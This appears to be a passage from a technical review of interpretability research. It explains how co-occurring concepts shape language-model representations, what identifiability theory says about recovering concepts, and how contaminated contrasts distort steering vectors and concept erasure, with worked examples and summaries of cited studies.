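They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words such as "the". They divided the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and made a list of 10,000 zeros and ones for each chunk, showing which of the words appeared in it. Then they trained a network of the same form as the toy model to compress and reconstruct each list. Each word served as a concept, so they knew the true value of every concept, which is rarely possible in a language model.

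The network's reconstruction of word i is

ĉᵢ = ReLU( ‖aᵢ‖²cᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ·aⱼ)cⱼ + bᵢ )

The term ‖aᵢ‖²cᵢ is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is interference from other words in the chunk. If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise. But "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so interference from "December" is evidence for "Christmas".

An extreme case shows why this saves resources. Suppose two words always appear together. With orthogonal vectors of length 1, the network reconstructs both perfectly, and the squared lengths add up to 2. It could instead give both words the same vector, with a squared length of ½. When the words appear, each gets ½ from its own signal and ½ from the other word's, for a total of 1, so the reconstruction is still perfect. But the squared lengths now add up to 1, and the two words take up one dimension instead of two.

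Weight decay, a standard part of training that penalizes large weights, favours the shared vector. More generally, filtering out interference takes a squared length of about 1 per word, or about 10,000 in total. A network that projects the data onto its main patterns of co-occurrence needs a total of only the width of its compressed layer, such as 1,000. A narrow layer also favours this solution because it has little room for separate directions. The main patterns do not capture real text perfectly, so some false readings remain, but the ReLU and a negative bias can suppress them.

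The trained networks showed both mechanisms. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed its value as about 0.2 instead of 1. In real chunks that contained "Christmas", the other words improved the reconstruction 81% of the time. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" in isolation, but in context it recovered more than half of the word's variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover more than half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words required a non-linear decoder.

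Words with related meanings formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay restored them at 800. The twelve months formed a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. Even words that the network reconstructed badly landed in sensible clusters, so tidy geometry did not guarantee an accurate representation.

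These networks reconstruct word lists rather than predict text. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters, and months arranged in a circle, in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, but they had trained it on the similar task of listing the words that had appeared so far. The experiments show that co-occurrence can produce this geometry, but not how much of the overlap in a large language model arises this way.

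### Why training runs agree

If the data determine how concepts overlap, networks that start from different random weights should arrange them similarly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this with small classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each classifier received evidence for between 6 and 90 classes, compressed it into a third as many dimensions and had to choose the class with the most evidence. The researchers computed the cosine between every pair of class vectors in each network, then correlated these cosines across pairs of networks.

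| How evidence for different classes co-occurred in training | Similarity between networks |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.17–0.18 |
| In fixed pairs | 0.25–0.47 |
| In a cycle, with neighbouring classes often active together | 0.80–0.92 |

The cyclic correlations made the arrangement largely reproducible, whereas with independent evidence it was mostly random. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the avoidance of interference. Paired classes became orthogonal in their classifiers, whereas words that occurred together became aligned in the WikiText networks. The tasks may explain the difference, since a classifier has to tell two active classes apart, which makes shared evidence harmful, while a network that reconstructs both words can use one as a clue to the other. Co-occurrence can therefore shape the geometry without always aligning concepts.

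### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts take several values that do not fit on a line. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two language models. In an idealized circle, each month lies 30 degrees from the next:

- January = (1, 0)
- February = (0.87, 0.5)
- June = (−0.87, 0.5)
- July = (−1, 0)

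The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding it to July gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is nearest to June, so the vector that moves January forward a month moves July back a month. Moving every month forward requires a rotation, which no fixed steering vector can provide.

Such circles refute only the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every concept has a direction. They are still compatible with linear readouts. In the idealized circle, each of the two coordinates is a linear function of the activation, and a probe can detect January by checking whether the first coordinate is above 0.9. In the WikiText network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance of the individual months, even though no two months were orthogonal.

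Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months from word counts. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The strongest patterns in a table of such counts are sine and cosine waves, so a model that captures them places the months on a circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the argument to other symmetries and used it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

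The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that governs how words co-occur. For months, the variable is presumably the time of year. "December" still appears with winter words and "July" with summer ones, which is enough to put the months in order. Filtering out direct co-occurrences therefore does not reliably separate related concepts.

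Circles can also arise without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. No two numbers appeared together more often than chance, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles, because sines and cosines are useful for this kind of addition. In another experiment, a network learned to give the direction from one American city to another, and its vectors came to contain a map. Keeping only the two map coordinates and replacing everything else with averages reduced accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates reduced it to 22%. The geometry in these cases comes from quantities the network uses in its calculations and would exist even if the network had dimensions to spare, so a circle in a language model doesn't prove superposition.

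### What removing overlap might remove

Many researchers try to undo overlap, for example by using sparse autoencoders to recover the individual concepts. Whether this loses information depends on why the concepts overlap. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons in *Spectral Superposition*. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely come up together, so a model can save space by storing them in the same dimensions. This overlap doesn't reflect any relation between the subjects, so separating them would lose nothing. The days of the week, by contrast, may share dimensions because they are related. A list of seven separate directions would omit their order, which the model may need.

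The WikiText networks give this argument some support, since much of what they store about "Beatles" is in its overlap with related words. Applying the argument to large language models is still an extrapolation from small ones.

Overlap also has disadvantages. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Kong and colleagues found in 2025 that networks with less interference performed better than others with the same number of parameters. In the classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, overlap let attackers cause errors by making small changes to the inputs. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class vectors became orthogonal, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

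Useful overlap also makes it harder to say what counts as a side effect of steering. A vector that raises both "Christmas" and "December" changes the activation much as ordinary text about Christmas would, while one that raises only "Christmas" is more selective but may produce activations unlike those that occurred in training. To steer one concept without the other, a researcher needs evidence of how the two vary separately, such as texts about Christmas in July.

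## The view that separation depends on the data and the assumptions

The first two views disagree about how a model stores concepts. Researchers in causal representation learning, a field that combines statistics and machine learning to recover the hidden factors behind data, first ask whether the available evidence could settle the disagreement. Moran and Aragam (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that two models can produce exactly the same data through completely different internal mechanisms. In that case, fitting the data better will never reveal the true factors, so researchers need other data or further assumptions.

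### Degrees of recovery

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model with parameters θ identifiable if different parameters always produce different data:

P_θ = P_θ′ only if θ = θ′

Here P_θ is the probability distribution of the data. One of their counterexamples is a program that simulates coin tosses. For each toss, it draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputs heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1 and σ = 2 from μ = 2 and σ = 4.

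The tosses do determine the ratio μ/σ, though. Most theorems therefore aim for recovery up to an equivalence relation, which means that any two sets of parameters that produce the same data must be related in a specified way. All the sets related to one another form an equivalence class. In the coin example, each class contains all the pairs with the same ratio.

Two equivalence relations matter for steering. Let c be the list of true concept values in a text and ĉ the list that some method recovers.

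- Recovery up to an invertible linear map means that ĉ = Bc, where B can be any invertible matrix.
- Recovery up to order and scale means that B can only reorder the concepts and multiply each by a non-zero constant.

Raising the recovered value ĉᵢ by 1 while holding the other recovered values fixed changes the true values by column i of B⁻¹. If the concepts are recovered up to order and scale, that column has a single non-zero entry and only one concept changes, but if they are recovered only up to a linear map, the column can have many non-zero entries and many concepts can change.

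In the example with sentiment and politeness, the two entries of h are such a linear recovery, with ĉ₁ = c₁ + 0.6c₂ and ĉ₂ = 0.8c₂. Raising ĉ₂ by 1 with ĉ₁ fixed raises politeness by 1.25 and lowers sentiment by 0.75. Linear recovery alone therefore does not identify the concept directions, but it does guarantee that every concept has a linear readout, which a researcher can find using labeled texts.

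### Two Gaussian concepts and their rotation

Take the same example, h = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that sentiment and politeness are independent and that each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures of them:

r₁ = 0.8c₁ + 0.6c₂

r₂ = −0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂

Each mixture has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so r₁ and r₂ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. They describe every activation exactly:

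h = r₁(1.16, 0.48) + r₂(−0.12, 0.64)

Both descriptions give h a mean of zero and a covariance matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two descriptions fit any number of activations equally well. Steering distinguishes them, because adding (1.16, 0.48), the supposed direction of r₁, raises sentiment by 0.8 and politeness by 0.6. Rotating the concepts by any other angle would give another description that fits, since the covariance matrix supplies only three different numbers, too few to determine the four entries of the two unknown directions.

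Other distributions can break the symmetry. Suppose each concept is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mixtures still have zero covariance, but they are no longer independent, because r₁ is 1.4 only when both concepts are +1, and r₂ is then always 0.2. Someone who knows that the true concepts are independent can therefore reject the mixtures as candidates for them.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the activation is an invertible linear mixture of independent concepts, at most one of which is Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the activations determine the concept directions up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that Darmois and Skitovich had proved this by the 1950s. Language fits these assumptions poorly because concepts such as Christmas and December are not independent, and because under superposition there are more concepts than dimensions.

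### Non-linear mixtures

If the data can be any smooth, invertible function of the hidden factors, independence no longer identifies them, whatever their distributions. Darmois showed why in 1952. In a dataset of people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. Tall and short people are equally likely to be above the 70th percentile, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so they explain all the data as two independent factors. But we could equally start from weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start from a mixture of the two.

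Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, used a slightly more general construction to prove that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, warned that this problem also affects deep learning. They proved that, for two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many invertible functions mix the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution stays the same. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot identify which set of factors produced it, and a representation that separates one set must mix the other.

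They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate factors such as shape and position. Random seeds and training settings affected the separation more than the choice of method did, and the models that separated factors well seemed impossible to identify without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) cautions that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, which may lead some methods to the true factors. The theorem rules out a method that works on all data, so researchers using unlabeled data have to say what structure they expect and why their method would exploit it.

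The linear representation hypothesis is one such assumption. If activations are linear in the concept values, Darmois's construction no longer applies, and the equivalence class shrinks to the invertible linear maps. The rotation in the earlier example is one of these maps, so linearity alone does not yield steering vectors that each change a single concept.

### What breaks the tie

Paired samples are the most direct remedy. Suppose a researcher rewrites a review to raise its sentiment by 1 and changes nothing else, and the activation moves by a₁. In the rotated description, the same edit raises r₁ by 0.8 and lowers r₂ by 0.6. Knowing that the edit changed only one factor rules out the rotated description. But if the rewriting also made the review more polite, the pair gives the wrong direction for sentiment. Pairs without concept labels can help too. Moran and Aragam describe methods that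 take two versions of the same image, in which some factors stay the same, and identify the shared part.

A second source of evidence is data from several environments, meaning collections in which the concepts vary differently. Suppose sentiment has a variance of 1 in news reports and 4 in product reviews, while politeness has a variance of 1 in both. The rotated factors r₁ and r₂ have zero covariance in the news reports, but their covariance in the reviews is −0.48 × 4 + 0.48 = −1.44. Only the true concepts are independent in both collections. If politeness also had a variance of 4 in the reviews, the rotated factors would remain independent and the reviews would add no information. With enough environments that differ in the right ways, this approach also works for non-linear mixtures, because each environment adds constraints. The researcher has to know which collection each text came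 from, but does not need concept labels.

An intervention sets a concept's value from outside, so that other concepts no longer influence it. For example, an experimenter could instruct randomly chosen reviewers to be polite. Selecting reviews that are already polite would not be an intervention, because polite reviewers may also be happier with the product. Researchers can use interventions to learn whether one concept causes another, which they generally cannot learn from correlations. According to Moran and Aragam, Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that recovering the causal relations among hidden factors requires at least one intervention on each factor, even when the mixture is linear. Interventions can also be used to find readouts. If sentiment and politeness are independent and an intervention changes only the variance of sentiment, the inverse covariance matrix of h changes by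 a multiple of w₁w₁ᵀ, where w₁ is the readout for sentiment.

Sparsity is an assumption rather than extra data. One version assumes that some measurements depend on only one factor. In the example, the second entry of h is 0.8c₂, which depends only on politeness, while in the rotated description both entries depend on both factors. This version may not suit real models, where single neurons often mix concepts. Sparse autoencoders instead assume that only a few features are active at once, and sparse shift autoencoders assume that only a few concepts differ between paired texts.

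None of these remedies guarantees that people can interpret a recovered factor. For example, Moran and Aragam note that principal components, the directions in which data vary most, are well defined but often hard to interpret.

### Identifying only the concepts of interest

Recovering every factor behind a text could take thousands of environments. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try the easier task of recovering only the concepts that a researcher cares about. They assume that each text is a function f of a hidden vector z, where f can be highly non-linear but must be differentiable and give different texts for different vectors. A basic concept is a vector a, and its value is the dot product a·z, so a is a readout. If the concept has the value b in a text, the text's hidden vector lies on the flat surface a·z = b. Fixing the values of several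 concepts gives a smaller flat surface. Such surfaces are called affine subspaces.

The evidence consists of one ordinary collection of texts and several filtered ones. The ordinary collection has a density p(z), which can take any form. To create a filtered collection, someone estimates the concept's value with some Gaussian noise of variance σ² and keeps the texts for which the estimate is b. The result is a concept-conditional distribution:

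p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(a·z − b)² / 2σ²)

Suppose that σ² = 1 and that two collections come from filtering for b = 1 and b = 3. Then

log [p₃(z) / p₁(z)] = 2(a·z) + constant

The ordinary density p(z) cancels in the ratio of the two densities, so it doesn't matter how the concept co-occurs with others in ordinary text. The function f doesn't matter either, because it rescales both densities by the same factor. A perfect classifier that tells the two collections apart would have to compute this ratio, so it would recover the concept's value up to scale and a constant shift.

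The theorem extends this to n concepts and shows that n + 2 collections, including the ordinary one, are typically enough. Besides the assumptions about f, it has four conditions:

- The concepts' vectors are linearly independent.
- The noise in the filters is Gaussian, with the same variance for every concept.
- For any two concepts, there is a collection filtered for the first but not the second, and vice versa.
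- The filters differ enough that some combination of the log ratios cancels all the squared terms and keeps a linear term for every concept, as in the example above.

For sentiment and politeness, four collections would be enough: an ordinary one, one filtered for a sentiment of 2, one for a politeness of 2, and one for a value of 1 on both. The researcher does not need to know which concepts each filter used. For five concepts in a hidden space of 1,000 dimensions, about seven collections are enough, whereas recovering the whole space takes about 1,000. In simulations with two to four concepts, the average correlation between the recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

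The condition on the filters is hard to meet in practice. If the people who select positive reviews are swayed by politeness, they are filtering for a mixture of positivity and politeness, and the method will recover that mixture. The theorem also provides readouts rather than concept directions, and adding a readout to the activation can change other concepts.

### Steering with a matrix

Rajendran and colleagues applied their ideas to truthfulness in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. The standard method for steering truthfulness, inference-time intervention, adds a fixed vector, such as the difference in means between true and false answers. They argue that averaging cancels out everything except truth, leaving a vector parallel to the readout a. This holds only if the readout and the concept direction point the same way, and they did not for sentiment and politeness.

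They also replaced the fixed average with a weighted one. For each new question x, their steering vector is

v(x) = Σᵢ s(x, i) · (hᵢ,true − hᵢ,false)

where s(x, i) is the similarity between the question and the i-th false example, measured by a separate model that represents sentences as vectors. The sum equals a fixed matrix multiplied by the question's sentence vector, hence the name "steering matrix". They tested it on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The last two columns measure how much each method disturbed the model, so lower values are better.

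| Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random vector | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 2.61 | 0.41 |

The matrix beat the difference in means by 0.7 percentage points but changed the model's predictions about 50% more, as measured by KL divergence. Rajendran and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It does not test their theorem, because they assumed that the model already represented truth linearly. It also does not measure selectivity, because KL divergence shows how much the model's predictions changed but not which concepts were affected.

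### What next-token prediction determines

Nobody gives a language model filtered collections during training, but the choice among possible next tokens supplies a similar kind of evidence. Recall that the log odds of token y over token y₀ are h · (γ(y) − γ(y₀)), where h is the last-layer activation and γ gives the unembedding vectors. For an activation with d dimensions, pick d tokens besides y₀ and make their differences γ(y) − γ(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. The log odds are then the entries of Lᵀh. If a second model with activations h̃ and matrix L̃ always gives the same probabilities, then Lᵀh = L̃ᵀh̃, and

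h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀh̃

If two models produce the same output for every text, a single matrix converts one model's last-layer activations into the other's. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021 for models that meet a diversity condition, which requires the activations and the differences between unembedding vectors to each span all d dimensions. Under this condition, the changes of coordinates that complicate whitening are the only ways to alter the last layer without altering the output.

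Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. If every unembedding vector has 0 as its third entry, for example, the third entry of h has no effect on the output, so two otherwise identical models could store entirely different things there. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when the parts of their activations and unembedding vectors that affect the output are linearly related.

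This led to their "all or none" theorem, which concerns whether a model represents a question such as "Is the text written in English?" linearly. It does if, when the question is appended to a text, the part of the new activation that determines the answer is a linear function of the text's original activation, plus a constant. A linear probe on the original activation can then predict the answer. The theorem shows that either all models with the same next-token distribution have this property or none do, provided that the property involves only the parts of the activations that affect the output.

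The result would explain why researchers find similar linear properties in different models, but not why any model has them. It also does not extend to angles, which a change of coordinates can alter without affecting the output. Researchers therefore cannot use the next-token distribution to settle the dispute over geometry between the first two views.

### From next tokens to concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, went a step further and related activations to the concepts behind the text. In their model, a hidden combination of concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y. Each concept has a finite number of possible values, and the concepts can influence one another in any way. Bayes' rule gives, for any combination c,

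log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y)

They averaged this over the combinations that y makes likely, subtracted the same expression for a reference token y₀, and equated the result with the log odds of a perfectly trained model:

h · (γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant − remainder

Under the diversity condition, d such equations can be solved for h. If the remainder is negligible, this gives

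h ≈ A · log p(c|x) + b

where log p(c|x) lists the log probabilities of all the combinations. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) adds that if the context nearly settles the concepts, h is a linear mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts. If two contexts differ in only one concept, the difference between their activations is then that concept's direction, and adding it changes the concept's log probability. But the matrix A is unknown, so next-token prediction recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture. Finding the direction still requires paired texts or some other tie-breaker.

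Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on the 27 concepts Park and colleagues had used. For models in the Llama 2 and Pythia families, they compared each concept's average difference with the weights of linear classifiers for all the concepts. As predicted, each classifier aligned with its own concept's difference and much less with those of other concepts. This is modest support, because the classifiers and the differences came from the same word pairs, which made some agreement likely, and because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

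### Does real text meet the conditions?

The diversity condition is easy to meet in its literal form. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and only 4,097 of them need suitable unembedding vectors. Liu and colleagues cite Roeder's argument that random initialization and training almost never produce exactly dependent vectors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) concludes that the condition requires very little of the data and is best regarded as a condition on the model.

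Nearly dependent difference vectors can still make the inferred activation inaccurate. For example, the difference vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) span the plane, but an error of 0.01 in one of the log odds can shift the second entry of the inferred activation by 1. Such errors are inevitable because no two separately trained models have identical output. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore studies how similar activations must be when the output distributions only nearly match.

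The assumption of perfect training also fails for real text. Marconato and colleagues note that a model with a fixed number of dimensions may be unable to match the true distribution. The softmax formula gives every sequence a probability above zero, including sequences that never occur in real text.

The remainder in Liu and colleagues' equation is a more serious problem. Let ε be the total probability, given the context and the next token, of every combination of concepts except the most likely one. The remainder contains logarithms of these small probabilities, which grow in magnitude as ε shrinks. To keep the remainder small, Liu and colleagues assume that the chosen tokens are associated with almost the same concepts, so that p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) differ by much less than 1/|log ε|. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify rigorously.

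The assumption also weakens the signal. If "king" and "queen" suggested almost the same concepts, the context would hardly affect which was more likely, so their log odds would contain little information about the context. In the equation, the same difference, p(c|y) − p(c|y₀), multiplies the term that contains this information. Making the difference small therefore shrinks the signal as well as the error, and doesn't necessarily reduce the error relative to the signal.

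Rajendran and colleagues argue that the data used to train large models are diverse enough to essentially meet their theorem's conditions, but they did not measure this. Moran and Aragam describe a related condition that is easier to check, under which every combination of the factors' values must occur. For sentiment and politeness, a collection of reviews must include some that are positive and polite, positive and rude, negative and polite, and negative and rude. If one kind is missing, a researcher can write examples of it before computing a steering vector.

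## What contrastive steering and erasure pick up when concepts co-occur

A collection of reviews may contain all four combinations of sentiment and politeness and still be badly unbalanced. Suppose that half the reviews are positive, and that 90% of the positive reviews but only 10% of the negative ones are polite. Each concept now has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. A researcher uses these reviews to compute the difference-in-means vector for sentiment.

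If activations are linear in the concepts, then h = Ac, where the columns of A are the concept directions. Averaging preserves sums, so the difference-in-means vector is

v = Σⱼ Δⱼaⱼ

Here Δⱼ is the mean value of concept j in the texts with the target concept, minus its mean value in the texts without it. For the target, this difference is 1. The vector is therefore the target's direction plus every other concept's direction, weighted by how unevenly that concept is spread over the two sets. In the example, Δ₂ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and

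v = a₁ + 0.8a₂ = (1, 0) + (0.48, 0.64) = (1.48, 0.64)

Adding v raises sentiment by 1 but also raises politeness by 0.8, even though v looks nearly right, with a cosine of 0.92 to a₁. The unwanted change in politeness comes from co-occurrence and would be just as large if a₁ and a₂ were orthogonal. More reviews from the same source would not reduce it. They would reduce only chance differences in how often a concept appears in the two sets, which are typically about 0.07 for a concept present in half of the texts, with 100 texts in each set.

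Balancing the sets removes the error. If equal shares of the positive and negative reviews are polite, Δ₂ is 0 and v = a₁. With politeness labels, a researcher can also get a₁ from the unbalanced collection by taking the difference between the positive and negative averages separately among the polite reviews and among the rude ones. Each difference equals a₁. Orthogonalizing v against a₂ would overcorrect, giving (0.64, −0.48), which lowers politeness by 0.6.

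Minimal pairs need no labels for the other concepts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a language model names 100 subjects and each subject fills a template twice, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The subject cancels in the subtraction. But the sentences in each pair differ in their last word, so the vector may also contain differences between the words "happy" and "sad" other than the emotion.

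Pairs that differ in several concepts can still be useful, as long as those concepts don't always change together. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs differ in the first but not the second. A collection in which every positive review is polite and every negative one is rude contains no such pairs.

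### What each extraction method assumes

The simplest contrastive method, Activation Addition, subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, so the vector includes every accidental difference between the two prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs, which cancels the accidental differences but leaves the systematic ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes both methods and uses the second.

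Another approach takes the first principal component of the pair differences, the direction along which they are largest overall. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) uses the first few components and assumes that the target concept causes the dominant change, while incidental changes average out. Assuming that incidental changes average out is safer for means than for principal components, which depend on squared differences. Suppose that each rewritten review gains 1 in sentiment, and that its politeness rises by 2 in half of the pairs and falls by 2 in the other half. The politeness changes cancel in the mean, leaving a₁. But their squares add up, so the first principal component changes politeness more than five times as much as sentiment.

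Sood therefore proposes tests that can reject a vector. They include estimating the components from two random halves of the pairs to see whether the results agree, and checking whether the components also track nuisances such as length. If the components are unstable or do not track the concept, Sood recommends reporting that no clean subspace exists.

Probe weights behave differently when concepts co-occur. In the example, a logistic-regression probe trained for long enough approaches the widest-margin boundary between positive and negative reviews, given by w₁ = (1, −0.75). The rare exceptions are enough for the probe to distinguish sentiment from politeness. In noisier data, it would also use politeness to predict sentiment. To steer with w₁, a researcher must first convert it into a steering direction. Multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations gave a₁ when the concepts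 varied independently, but here it gives 0.25v, which is again contaminated with politeness.

| Vector | What must hold | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Every other concept has the same average in both sets | Steering also changes topic, style or another concept that differed between the sets |
| First principal component of pair differences | The target causes the largest change across the pairs | The vector tracks another change, or differs between halves of the data |
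| Probe weights | The data include exceptions to any co-occurrence, and the readout points along the concept direction | The probe classifies well, but adding its weights has little effect or shifts other concepts |

### Contaminated contrasts in practice

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately confounded concepts with topics. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and grouped its instructions into five topics. For each concept, they computed a steering vector using a close variant of the difference in means, once from data with the natural mix of topics and once from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Its steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction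 following, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the component along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

They also tested a filter that needs concept labels but not topic labels. It keeps the part of the vector in directions where the target's texts vary more than the texts for other concepts. The filtered vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. The filter depends on the other texts also varying in topic, so it might miss a confound found only in the target's texts.

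Confounds also arise by accident. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that classified whether one statement follows from another. It accepted valid inferences but failed to flag contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob". They computed a vector from the model's activations on problems it got right and problems it got wrong. When they added this vector only on the types of problem the model had been getting wrong, its accuracy rose to 100%, and they appeared to have repaired its reasoning.

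They then added the vector to problems the model already solved, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. In the data used to build the vector, success coincided almost perfectly with one answer label, so the vector mostly pushed the model towards a label. A vector from the first principal component did about as badly, at 44.2%. In the derivation's terms, Δ for the label was close to 1, and no linear method could make up for the lack of examples where success and the label didn't coincide.

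Other mixtures are harder to predict from the names of the datasets. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built an "unsafe" vector from the most harmful and the safe examples in a collection of prompts with responses. The vector contained components related to refusal, perhaps because harmful requests and refusals tend to occur together. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Image generators have the same problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates how a vector for age can also encode gender if most of the old people in the data are men.

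### Erasing a concept

Co-occurrence also makes it harder to remove a concept from activations, for instance so that a program screening job applications cannot use gender. Linear erasure aims to change the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation, because every linear score then has the same average in both classes, whereas if the means differ, a score along the difference between them carries information about the concept.

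*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes each activation's component along the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps until no classifier beats chance. One round is usually not enough. In the example, the first classifier finds w₁, and removing it leaves only each activation's component along a₂, which equals 0.6c₁ + c₂. This number is still higher for positive reviews, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only dimension left and politeness along with it.

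Removing the difference between the class means directly takes fewer steps. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed the neighbours of other words less. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for the linear edit that makes the class means coincide while changing the activations as little as possible on average. The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the edit.

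Now erase sentiment from the reviews by projecting out v = (1.48, 0.64). The activations collapse onto a line, and a review's position on it is proportional to

c₂ − 0.8c₁

| Review | Share of all reviews | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, polite | 45% | 0.2 |
| Positive, rude | 5% | −0.8 |
| Negative, polite | 5% | 1 |
| Negative, rude | 45% | 0 |

After erasure, positive and negative reviews have the same average position, 0.1, so the linear trace of sentiment is gone. But the distance between the average activations of polite and rude reviews has also shrunk, from 1.61 to 0.18, about 11% of its original length. Some of that loss was intended, because part of the original distance came from the sentiment of polite reviews. The rest is damage to the representation of politeness, since polite reviews are now at either 0.2 or 1, depending on their sentiment.

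The erasure is also incomplete because the four positions are all different, so a non-linear classifier could recover both concepts for every review. Among polite reviews alone, position predicts sentiment perfectly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear classifiers can often recover linearly erased concepts in practice, and calls non-linear erasure largely an open problem.

### Why a correlated concept suffers

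No other projection would have avoided this damage. Suppose that after erasure some linear score still measured politeness and nothing else. Its average would be 0.9 for positive reviews and 0.1 for negative ones, the same as the averages for politeness itself. But erasure, by definition, makes the two averages equal, so no such score can exist. Any linear score that still tracks politeness must therefore include an offset for sentiment, like the −0.8c₁ above.

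He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, for any two associated yes-or-no concepts, an edit that equalizes the class means of the first must either destroy the linear signal of the second or leave the first linearly readable among texts with the same value of the second.

A similar result holds for perfect erasure, which stops non-linear classifiers as well. If the edited activation still determined politeness exactly, a classifier could predict sentiment from it with 90% accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) observes that general erasure methods often lose a lot of other information, and derives the conditions the data must meet for perfect erasure to be possible.

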